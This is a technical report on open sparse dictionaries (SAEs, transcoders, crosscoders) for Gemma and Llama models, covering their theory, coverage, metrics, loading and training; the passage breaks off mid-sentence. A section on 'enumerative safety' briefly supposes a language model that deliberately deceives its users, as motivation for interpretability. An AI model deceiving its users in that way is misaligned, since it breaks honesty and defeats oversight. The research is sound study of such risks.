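# Open sparse dictionaries for every layer of Gemma and Llama models

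## What a dictionary for every layer is, and why people wanted one

Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are public collections of small neural networks that researchers use to study the inside of larger ones. Each small network takes the long list of numbers that an open language model produces at one place inside it and rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as a Polish surname or a closing bracket. Google DeepMind made *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) for its Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's Gemma 3 family. A released collection of this kind is called a suite, and a suite is layer-complete if it has at least one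 dictionary for every layer of the model.

Sparse dictionaries are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by breaking down its internal computation. The reason for wanting one at every layer depends on what a layer does.

### What a transformer layer does

A transformer, the usual type of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. In its simplest form, the MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by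 a second matrix to get back to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this as two equations, which for layer $l$ and a single token come to:

$$x_{mid}^{(l)} = x_{pre}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} attn^{(l,h)}$$

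$$x_{pre}^{(l+1)} = x_{mid}^{(l)} + MLP^{(l)}(x_{mid}^{(l)})$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention sublayer. The running vector $x$, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. It is the only channel from early layers to later ones. A dictionary can therefore be placed at any of three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, or the residual stream after both outputs have been added.

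### Why the neurons will not do as a list

Trying to list what a language model represents by going through its neurons mostly fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The approach partly works in some image models, where many neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of a language model's residual stream to mean anything, because one could rotate all the stream's vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that read them, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates.

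Most later work rests on the explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Suppose that a model represents each feature (a property such as "this text is in German") as a direction in the space of activations. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means using these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. When one feature is active, its vector also points slightly along the others, so they look faintly active too. But if each feature is rare, two are seldom active at once, and a nonlinear function can filter out the faint signals.

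They tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored extra ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more elaborate arrangements. A purely linear network never stored extra features. Another network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing each value cleanly takes two neurons, so the network could handle only 20 features that way. When the features were rare enough, it handled more features than it had neurons.

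These experiments prove that superposition can happen in networks whose features the experimenters chose themselves. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how much carries over to real models. The hypothesis is plausible for language models because they store information about so many rare things. The paper gives its authors as an example. A language model can identify several of them, although their names must turn up less than once in a million tokens. Dedicating a neuron to each such person would be a great waste.

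### How a sparse autoencoder separates what is mixed

If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. Recovering such a list from examples is an old problem in mathematics, sparse dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap way of attacking it. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, the SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes

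$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line, the encoder, produces $M$ numbers, where $M$ is the width of the dictionary and is much larger than $n$. In Llama Scope's narrower dictionaries, $M$ is eight times $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of these numbers to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each nonzero number by its own column of $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in activation space, and adds up the results. Training uses no concept labels and adjusts the weights so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few of the numbers are nonzero.

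Each of the $M$ units is a latent. Researchers can study a latent from the encoder side, by finding which texts activate it and how strongly, or from the decoder side, by comparing its direction with others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had a language model describe what activated each latent, then scored how well the description predicted activations on new text. In the residual stream of a small model, SAE latents scored well above individual coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. The scoring method may partly explain this, since latents in late layers are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, and the describing model was not given that information.

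Many papers use "feature" both for a unit of the dictionary an SAE learns and for something the language model itself is thought to represent. Lieberum and colleagues call the first a latent and the second a feature, and this report does the same. A latent may capture a feature, capture part of one, or correspond to nothing the model uses. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and "we'll", or those in "don't" and "won't". The dictionary alone can't show whether the model has one apostrophe feature or three.

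### Three numbers that describe a dictionary

Suppose an activation vector has two entries, $x = (3, 1)$, and one latent is active on it, with value 3 and direction $(1, 0)$. Without the bias, the reconstruction is $3 \times (1, 0) = (3, 0)$.

The first number is L0, the count of active latents, averaged over many tokens. On this token it is 1.

The reconstruction misses $(0, 1)$, which has squared length 1. The squared length of $x$ is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, so a tenth of it is missing. The usual measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is similar, but it divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared error of always guessing the mean activation, with both errors averaged over a dataset. If the mean is $(0, 0)$, the ratio on our token is also a tenth. If the mean is $(2, 1)$, guessing it would miss $x$ by $(1, 0)$, which also has squared length 1. The ratio is then 1, so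 the reconstruction is no better on this token than a constant guess.

The third number, delta loss, is how much worse the model predicts the next token when $(3, 0)$ replaces $(3, 1)$ and the remaining layers run on it. If the model's loss goes from 2.00 to 2.05, the delta loss is 0.05. The same FVU can come with a delta loss of zero, if no later layer uses the second entry, or a large one, if the whole prediction depends on that entry.

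Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three sites in Gemma 2, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They conjecture that a single sublayer contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in that part is small overall, whereas an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream. Delta losses from different sites are therefore not directly comparable. FVU and delta loss are also hard to interpret without L0, since a dictionary can usually reduce its error by making more latents active.

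### From describing states to describing steps

An SAE describes what is in a vector but not how the model got from one vector to the next, which Dunefsky and colleagues saw as a problem. Suppose one SAE latent before an MLP responds to Polish surnames, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it helps to activate some latent after the MLP. The experiment cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether the later latent is inactive in some sentences where the Polish one is active. This is because the path between the two latents runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. Averaging over many inputs is possible, but the average doesn't show what mattered on any particular one.

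Their remedy was the transcoder, an idea that others had proposed but not explored. It has the same two equations as an SAE and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP and has to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} \approx MLP(x)$$

Because the transcoder can stand in for the MLP, the dense neurons drop out of the account. The direct contribution of one transcoder latent to another in a later layer is the first latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the second latent's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the text. The dot product is a fixed property of the weights, and so it holds for every input. (Influence that travels through attention needs separate treatment.)

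A plain transcoder has trouble imitating a real MLP, however. With only a few latents active, it can apply only a low-rank linear map to its input, that is, one that responds to few directions, whereas the MLP's own behaviour near any given input is of much higher rank. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear shortcut from input to output, which turns the transcoder into a skip transcoder:

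$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The shortcut appears to help considerably. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, with 32 active latents, splicing in an SAE raised the loss by 1.10%, a plain transcoder by 1.23% and a skip transcoder by 0.73%. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE raised it by 1.60% and the skip transcoder by 0.53%. Lieberum and colleagues also found that plain transcoders did more damage than SAEs on the MLP output of Gemma 2 2B at equal L0, although Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in older and smaller models. However, whatever passes through $W_{skip}$ bypasses the latents, so a list of active latents leaves it out.

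Two other designs span several layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on activations from several layers, so that a single latent can have a direction in each. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* uses one to replace a model's MLPs so that researchers can graph which latents influenced which.

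### The ambition to list everything

The most ambitious reason to build dictionaries for a whole model is safety. Testing cannot show that a model will never deliberately deceive its users, because the dangerous input may be one that nobody tried. Elhage and colleagues suggested that if researchers could identify every feature in a model, they could make statements that begin with "for all features", and such statements would cover problems nobody had thought to test for. Cunningham and colleagues took up this aim under the name "enumerative safety".

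Elhage and colleagues saw that checking the list of features for dangerous entries is the wrong test. A model that knows about the world has to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a novel, so a "deception" entry would prove nothing. They thought it might be possible to show that no feature to do with deception takes part in certain circuits, which are sets of connected steps inside the model that together produce some behaviour. The safety argument therefore needs the connections as well as the list. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, returned to the thought that a complete set of features would give researchers something to enumerate over, and called it "a vague, highly speculative idea".

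The dictionaries available for large models before mid-2024 could not have supported such an attempt. A comparison by He and colleagues shows that the SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet covered the residual stream only at the middle layer, and those for OpenAI's GPT-4 covered it only at one layer about five sixths of the way up. They had up to 34 million and 16 million latents respectively, but even a dictionary that wide can list only what is in the stream at its layer. It misses anything the model computes later, as well as anything that an early layer computed, a neighbouring layer used, and a further layer cancelled before that point. With such a dictionary, "for all features" would have meant only the features at a single layer, such as layer 20.

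A single dictionary is not enough to map a circuit, because a circuit needs at least two connected points and the dictionary supplies points at only one depth. One can measure how a latent at the middle layer affects the final output, but the neurons in between remain uninterpreted. Both models were also proprietary, so outsiders could not train the missing dictionaries themselves.

Work on small models had already gone further. Cunningham and colleagues took a layer-5 latent that predicts closing brackets and searched for the latents in earlier layers that activate it. The main obstacle for larger models was the expense of training so many dictionaries. Training one for every layer also means counting the same feature repeatedly. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which three features persist through a handful of layers and appear as thirteen in separate SAEs. The combined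 dictionaries therefore have more entries than there are features to capture, and they may still have gaps, since wider SAEs capture features that narrower ones miss altogether. Lieberum and colleagues listed the size of those gaps as an open problem. They nonetheless judged coverage of every layer and sublayer essential for circuit analysis on larger models, and released Gemma Scope so that others could attempt that analysis.

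## Choosing a suite: what each release covers

Choosing a suite also means choosing a language model, because a dictionary describes the activations of the model it was trained on and, at best, those of close relatives. Three suites are meant to cover every layer. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, and a group based mainly at Fudan University released Llama Scope that October. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025.

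The table below lists dictionaries for base models and chat models. A base model has learned only to predict text. A chat model has had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which changes its weights somewhat. Layer numbers start at 0, and "three sites" means the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Widths are powers of two, so 16K stands for 16,384 latents. Rounding varies between sources. For 262,144 latents, McDougall and colleagues write "256k" in their paper and "262k" in their file names.

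| Suite and model | Layers | Dictionaries | Widths | L0 | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | SAEs at three sites; transcoders | 16K, 65K (transcoders 16K) | several levels | none |
| The same, extra widths | 12 (1M also at 5 and 19) | residual-stream SAEs | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K, 1M | several levels | none |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | SAEs at three sites | 16K, 131K | several levels | residual stream at layers 9, 20, 31 |
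| The same, extra widths | 20 (1M also at 9 and 31) | residual-stream SAEs | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | several levels | none |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22, 34 of 46 | residual-stream SAEs | 131K | several levels | none |
| Llama Scope, Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | SAEs at three sites; transcoders | 32K, 131K | 50 | none |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | all | SAEs at three sites; transcoders | 16K, 262K | about 10 and 100 | all |
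| The same, fuller range | four per model | SAEs at three sites; transcoders | 16K, 65K, 262K (residual stream also 1M) | about 10, 50 and 150 | all |
| The same, crosscoders | the same four, jointly | crosscoders on the residual stream | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | about 50 and 150 | all |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 270M and 1B | all, jointly | cross-layer transcoders | 262K, 524K | about 50 and 150 | both |

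### Counting the dictionaries and their latents

Lieberum and colleagues describe Gemma Scope as more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents. The core of it is a regular grid, with two widths at each of three sites in every layer of two models. For Gemma 2 2B that makes 26 × 3 × 2 = 156 SAEs, and for Gemma 2 9B it makes 42 × 3 × 2 = 252, or 408 together. The latents in the grid number

$$78 \times (16{,}384 + 65{,}536) = 6{,}389{,}760$$

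for the smaller model, which has 78 combinations of layer and site, and

$$126 \times (16{,}384 + 131{,}072) = 18{,}579{,}456$$

for the larger one. The grid therefore holds about 25 million latents, which is short of 30 million. Another 23 SAEs make up the difference: the extra widths, the three layers of the 27B model, and the chat SAEs for the 9B model. Six of them have about a million latents each and contribute 6.3 million. The other 17 add 2.7 million, for a total of 33.9 million. The transcoders for Gemma 2 2B would add another 0.4 million.

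This count includes each combination of model, site, layer and width once, but Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs for each, at different levels of sparsity, for a total of more than 2,000. For example, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at a width of 262K, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository has versions with an average L0 of 11, 21, 36, 121 and 243, among others.

These totals are a poor guide to how many different things the latents stand for. A 16K dictionary and a 65K dictionary at the same site describe the same activations, and latents also repeat from layer to layer. Lieberum and colleagues expect many of the 30 million to overlap. Someone who wants a single list for Gemma 2 2B might take the 65K residual-stream SAE at each layer, at one level of sparsity. That list has 26 × 65,536 entries, or about 1.7 million, and will still contain repeats.

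For Llama Scope, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of two widths at four positions in each layer (the three sites and the transcoder). They used only one level of sparsity, so the whole release contains 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries. He and colleagues call them all SAEs, although 64 are transcoders. Across all 32 layers, the 128 positions have 128 × (32,768 + 131,072) = 20,971,520 latents, or about 21 million.

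Gemma Scope 2 is far larger. The five Gemma 3 models have 18, 26, 34, 48 and 62 layers, or 188 in total. Four positions and two widths per layer make 1,504 dictionaries for the base models and as many again for the chat models. This grid alone has about 419 million latents, counted the same way as Gemma Scope's 33.9 million. Each dictionary also comes at two levels of sparsity, and each transcoder comes with and without the linear shortcut described earlier, so the grid has 7,520 separate dictionaries. But half of the 419 million latents are revised versions of the other half, because McDougall and colleagues made each chat dictionary by training its base counterpart a little further.

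### Where "every layer" stops

For Gemma 2 27B, the largest Gemma 2 model, Gemma Scope has only three residual-stream SAEs, at layers 10, 22 and 34 of 46, so it misses any feature that appears and disappears between those layers. It also covers only three layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. It includes transcoders only for Gemma 2 2B. A researcher can therefore use Gemma Scope to list the features present at each layer of the 9B base model, but not to trace how its MLPs turn one set of latents into the next, as transcoders would allow.

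Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of every model, but it offers the fuller range of settings at only four layers per model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. These are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 in the 4B model, and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model. McDougall and colleagues label the sparsity levels small (an L0 of 10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) and large (60 to 150). For most tasks they suggest medium, with a width of 65K or 262K, but medium dictionaries exist only at the four depths. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of SAEs across several model families, mentions the same gap. Following the recommendation on Gemma 3 27B therefore limits a user to 4 of its 62 layers, and covering all 62 means accepting either very few active latents per token or rather many.

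One reasonable approach is to look for a concept with medium dictionaries at the four depths, then use the every-layer grid to narrow down where it first appears. But the two sets of latents come from different training runs, so a latent in one may not have an exact match in the other.

The multi-layer dictionaries have gaps as well. Each crosscoder in Gemma Scope 2 covers the residual stream only at the same four layers. It is "weakly causal": each latent reads from one of the four layers and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones, so information from later layers isn't used to reconstruct earlier ones. A latent that spans layers 9 and 17 of the 4B model is evidence that something persists, but it doesn't show what happened to it in the seven layers between. Cross-layer transcoders cover every layer, but they exist only for the 270M and 1B models, since the resources they need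 grow steeply with depth. The download page for the 4B chat model describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, but that text seems to be carried over from the smaller models' pages.

Llama Scope has the most even coverage of the three, because every position in every layer has the same two widths and the same L0 of 50. However, it covers only one model, with no alternative levels of sparsity and no chat version. None of the three suites has a dictionary for every part of the computation. For example, none covers how attention is distributed over earlier tokens.

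### Using a base dictionary on a chat model

The missing chat versions would matter less if dictionaries for a base model worked on the chat model made from it. Two groups have tested this, with partly encouraging results.

Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and then replaced its residual-stream activations with SAE reconstructions. SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model, but they compared less well on FVU. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly re-weight features the base model already had, while adding some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. A base SAE that missed those features would reconstruct the activations less accurately without raising the loss much.

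He and colleagues tested all 64 of their residual-stream SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the base model the SAEs were trained on, using about 4,000 chat histories. Only the two SAEs at the last layer did significantly worse than on the base model. At layer 15, the wider SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The researchers warn against reading this as a better fit, since errors may matter less in the chat task.

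Both tests rely heavily on next-token loss, which could miss chat-specific features. A researcher who finds a latent for medical questions in a base dictionary can probably use it on the chat model. But failing to find a latent there that tracks whether the model is about to refuse is only weak evidence that the chat model has no such feature.

The dictionaries for chat models also differ in their training data. For the Gemma 2 9B chat SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues wrapped ordinary pretraining documents in conversation markers. McDougall and colleagues took real user prompts from two public collections and had the Gemma 3 models answer them, so their training data includes the models' own replies, presumably with some refusals and apologies.

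Llama Scope was trained on texts of at most 1,024 tokens, which is a further limitation for long conversations. On documents of 8,192 tokens, He and colleagues found that L0 rose from 50 to 55 and that reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. The loss is modest, and they expect a little more training on long texts to reduce it.

### Other open dictionaries

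Several smaller releases fill particular gaps. The most important for tracing computations comes from Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), whose open-source library *circuit-tracer* makes attribution graphs, which show which latents influenced which on a given prompt. The library uses Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, and the team trained new ones for Llama 3.2 1B and five Qwen 3 models, from 0.6B to 14B.

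They also trained cross-layer transcoders, two sets for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The smaller Gemma set has 426,000 latents, or 16,384 for each of 26 layers. The larger has 2.5 million, or about 98,000 per layer. Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders* presents the larger set, which people can browse on the web. The Llama set has 524,000 latents. With these sets, Gemma 2 2B has SAEs at three sites, ordinary transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, all at every layer. Among the models in the three main suites, only Gemma 3 270M and 1B have the same combination from a single source.

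The supported transcoders listed on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now include Gemma Scope 2's for all five model sizes, in base and chat versions, and a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. Version 0.5.0, dated 18 April in Decode Research's *Releases*, added support for a set of transcoders for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Llama Scope's transcoders are not listed. Hanna and colleagues designed the library to accept transcoders from elsewhere, but users must supply a configuration file, possibly some loading code, and the texts that most strongly activate each latent.

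Another community release, *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, provides a different kind of residual-stream SAE for three models that already have suites: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Each SAE has 32,768 latents. In a Matryoshka SAE, smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The dictionaries here consist of the first 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. This nesting pushes common, general properties, such as parts of speech, into the low-numbered latents. The trainers used leftover computing time, did little tuning, and trained each SAE on 750 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope. They describe the release as covering all layers, but their tables for the two Gemma 2 models omit the last layer.

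EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also trained a set of residual-stream SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, both chat models. The 70B SAE is valuable because no layer-complete suite covers a Llama model of that size, but like the early dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, it covers only one layer.

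The newest models seem to have no suite that covers every layer. In August 2026, Google's documentation still listed Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, as the current release, and PyPI lists no transcoders for Gemma 4 or Llama 4. Researchers who need dictionaries for a newer model train their own. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses SAEs trained for the study on Gemma 4 E2B, a small model that accepts images as well as text. They have 6,144 latents, read the residual stream at layer 26 of 35, and were trained only on the 280 positions that represent parts of an image. This suited a study of visual concepts, but the SAEs don't cover text or the other 34 layers. For now, anyone who wants a released dictionary for every layer needs to work with an older Gemma or Llama model.

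### Licences and loading

The easiest way to look at a dictionary is on Neuronpedia, a website that requires no code and shows the texts that activate each latent, with a label if one exists. The page for *4-llamascope-res-32k*, the narrower residual-stream SAE at layer 4 of Llama Scope, also gives the dictionary's settings and instructions for loading it. Neuronpedia also hosts latents from both Gemma suites and can generate attribution graphs in the browser for some models, including Gemma 2 2B.

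For experiments, most people will want SAELens, a Python library that downloads a dictionary given its release name and identifier. For the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, a suitable release is `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, with the identifier `layer_17_width_262k_l0_medium`. The sample code on that model's download page loads layer 12, which is one of the four chosen layers in the 270M and 12B models but not in the 4B model, so users should change it. Folders with names ending in `_all` hold dictionaries for every layer, and the matching folders without that ending hold those for the four chosen layers. The L0 labels small, medium and large are approximate, and each dictionary's configuration file records its actual L0.

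Llama Scope's file names give each dictionary's type, layer and width. L15R-8x is the residual-stream SAE at layer 15, with eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. A, M or TC in place of R stands for attention output, MLP output or transcoder. OpenMOSS's *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXTC-32x* repository holds the wider transcoders, with a folder for each layer.

All three suites allow free reuse. Both Gemma suites have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which requires attribution, and He and colleagues released Llama Scope under the Apache 2.0 licence. These licences cover only the dictionaries. Experiments also need the underlying language models, which have their own licences.

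### Which suite for which job

The best starting point for finding a concept is usually a residual-stream SAE from Gemma Scope 2 at one of the four depths, with medium L0 and a width of 65K or 262K, loaded through SAELens. The older suites are better for a search that must cover every layer at moderate sparsity. Llama Scope has an L0 of 50 throughout, and Gemma Scope has a choice of L0 levels at every layer of the 2B and 9B models. However, these suites cover older models, which may not show the behaviour of interest.

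The clearest reason to choose Gemma Scope 2 is to study chat behaviour, since it is the only one of the three suites with chat dictionaries at every layer. Each chat dictionary began as a copy of a base dictionary, so a researcher can compare the two versions of a latent to see what fine-tuning changed. Someone committed to Llama can apply Llama Scope to the Instruct model, avoiding the last layer and interpreting failed searches cautiously.

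Gemma 2 2B is the most convenient model for circuit tracing. It has both kinds of transcoder, and Hanna and colleagues report that their library can run it on the free graphics processors in Google Colab, an online notebook service. Larger models may need up to 40 GB of graphics memory. Gemma 3 offers a more capable model and a chat version, and Gemma Scope 2, which covers it, has a CC-BY-4.0 licence. The library loads the Gemma 3 transcoders through NNSight, the slower of its two backends, from copies of the repositories in which `mwhanna/` replaces `google/`. Decode Research notes that prompts for Gemma 3 chat models must begin with the usual markers that open a user's turn. It also reports that before version 0.3.1, released in January 2026, the library left out the linear shortcut when it calculated the error terms of skip transcoders, so older graphs overstate the unexplained part.

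Comparing widths requires dictionaries that differ in little else. Gemma Scope has a set made for this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with six widths that double from 16K to 524K. Lieberum and colleagues trained them all with the same range of penalties on active latents. The 1M SAEs at those layers are not part of the set because their penalties came from a different range. Gemma Scope 2 has fewer widths in its fuller range, with larger gaps between them, but it has them at four depths in ten models. McDougall and colleagues also trained one combination of width and L0 several times from different random starting points, which helps separate the effect of width from variation between training runs. If a latent appears in only one of two SAEs of the same width, its absence from a wider one is weak evidence that width made the difference.

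## How the suites were trained and what that cost

All three suites were trained in roughly the same way. Each team ran a language model over a large body of text, collected its activations, shuffled them, scaled them to a standard size and fitted the dictionaries. Then they undid the scaling so that users could apply the dictionaries to ordinary activations. The suites differ mainly in how the fitting keeps nearly all latents at zero, which is why Gemma Scope has irregular L0 values such as 36 and 121, while Llama Scope has 50 everywhere.

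### Preparing the activations

Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. They later tested the SAEs on several types of text, and the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection. The researchers suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. Gemma Scope 2 uses text like Gemma 3's pretraining data. Llama Scope uses SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers.

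Gemma Scope trained its SAEs of width 16K on 4 billion tokens, those of width 1M on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion.

At the attention site, both Gemma suites use the concatenated outputs of the individual heads, before a matrix maps them into the residual stream. A latent's direction there lies in the space of head outputs. Comparing it with residual-stream directions requires first applying that matrix and the normalisation that follows it.

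Activations from the same document tend to resemble each other, so a batch taken in reading order would have little variety. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million. They guess that a perfect shuffle would not have helped much, but did not check. Llama Scope kept a buffer of activations, drew from it at random, and refilled and reshuffled it whenever half was gone.

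The next step is to scale the activations, because their lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Training usually minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for active latents. If the vectors at one layer are ten times as long as at another, the squared errors are about a hundred times as large, and the same penalty has a hundredth of the influence. Gemma Scope therefore divided the activations at each site by a constant that made their mean squared length 1, which allowed similar settings to be used everywhere. Llama Scope did much the same, with a target length of 64, the square root of the number of entries in each vector (4,096).

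### JumpReLU: a threshold for each latent

The encoder first gives each latent a score, $z$. Early SAEs then applied a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why this works poorly. Suppose a latent scores 2 on Polish surnames and between −0.4 and 0.4 on everything else. After the ReLU, it is still faintly active on many unrelated tokens. Lowering every score by 0.4 would remove these activations, but it would also reduce the 2 to 1.6, making the reconstruction too small. The penalty usually used with a ReLU makes the shrinkage worse. It grows with the sum of the activations, so training can reduce it by making correct activations smaller.

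JumpReLU, the function in both Gemma suites, has a separate threshold $\theta$ for each latent:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the surnames keep their score of 2 and everything else goes to zero. The training loss for Gemma Scope is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active latents and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. Since the price is the same however strongly a latent is active, there is no reward for shrinking it.

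The difficulty is in learning the thresholds. Training moves each parameter according to how the loss responds to a tiny change in it. Raising a threshold from 0.500 to 0.501 changes nothing on almost any given token, so the gradient is zero and the threshold would never move. But the loss averaged over many tokens does change, because a few scores fall in the gap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope for latent $i$:

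$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $I_i$ is the extra squared error from switching the latent off when its score is exactly at the threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of scores there. If a borderline activation reduces the error by less than $\lambda$, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold, whereas a larger reduction makes training lower it. The threshold settles where the reduction in error equals the penalty $\lambda$.

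To estimate this slope from a batch, the method uses only scores within a narrow window around the threshold. The SAE still runs with the real jump, but the gradient calculation substitutes an invented slope inside the window, a technique called a straight-through estimator. Lieberum and colleagues found that too wide a window makes the SAE sparse but less accurate, while too narrow a window makes the estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE isn't sparse. They chose a width of 0.001 for every SAE.

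Because JumpReLU compares each latent's score with a threshold, the number of active latents varies from token to token, and a complicated token can have more than a simple one. A latent with an activation of zero may have scored just under the threshold, and such near misses are visible in the scores before the JumpReLU. The L0 values are irregular because Lieberum and colleagues chose a range of sparsity penalties, and training determined the L0 that each one produced.

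### TopK: the fifty largest

Llama Scope instead used TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

He and colleagues changed the standard recipe in three ways, starting with how latents are ranked. The size of a latent's contribution to the reconstruction is its activation times the length of its decoder direction, so ranking by activation alone can put latents in the wrong order. For example, an activation of 2 with a direction of length 0.5 contributes less than an activation of 1.5 with a direction of length 1. The usual remedy, which the Gemma suites use, is to reset every direction to length 1 after each training step. He and colleagues instead let the lengths vary and ranked latents by the product. In their comparison, the standard version explained at least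 0.05 less of the variance, but they suspect a bug in their implementation of it, so this is weak evidence for the change.

They also lowered $K$ gradually, from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training. In a test at layer 15 with $K$ fixed at 50 from the start, the latents did not become active until about a third of the way through training. Both versions ended with the same error, but the gradual one reached it faster.

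After training, He and colleagues made one last change, replacing the ranking with a fixed threshold chosen so that 50 latents are active on average. This turns the SAE into a JumpReLU one, and it made almost no difference to sparsity or error on the 32 narrower residual-stream SAEs. It lets a researcher who cares about one latent calculate its activation from its own encoder weights. Under strict TopK, that activation depends on the rest of the dictionary, since a latent in 51st place is off only because 50 others are stronger. The fixed threshold is also why L0 could rise above 50 on long documents.

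### Undoing the scaling

A dictionary fitted to scaled activations would give nonsense on raw ones, so both teams folded the scaling into the weights before release. If $C$ is the constant by which Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations, the released parameters are

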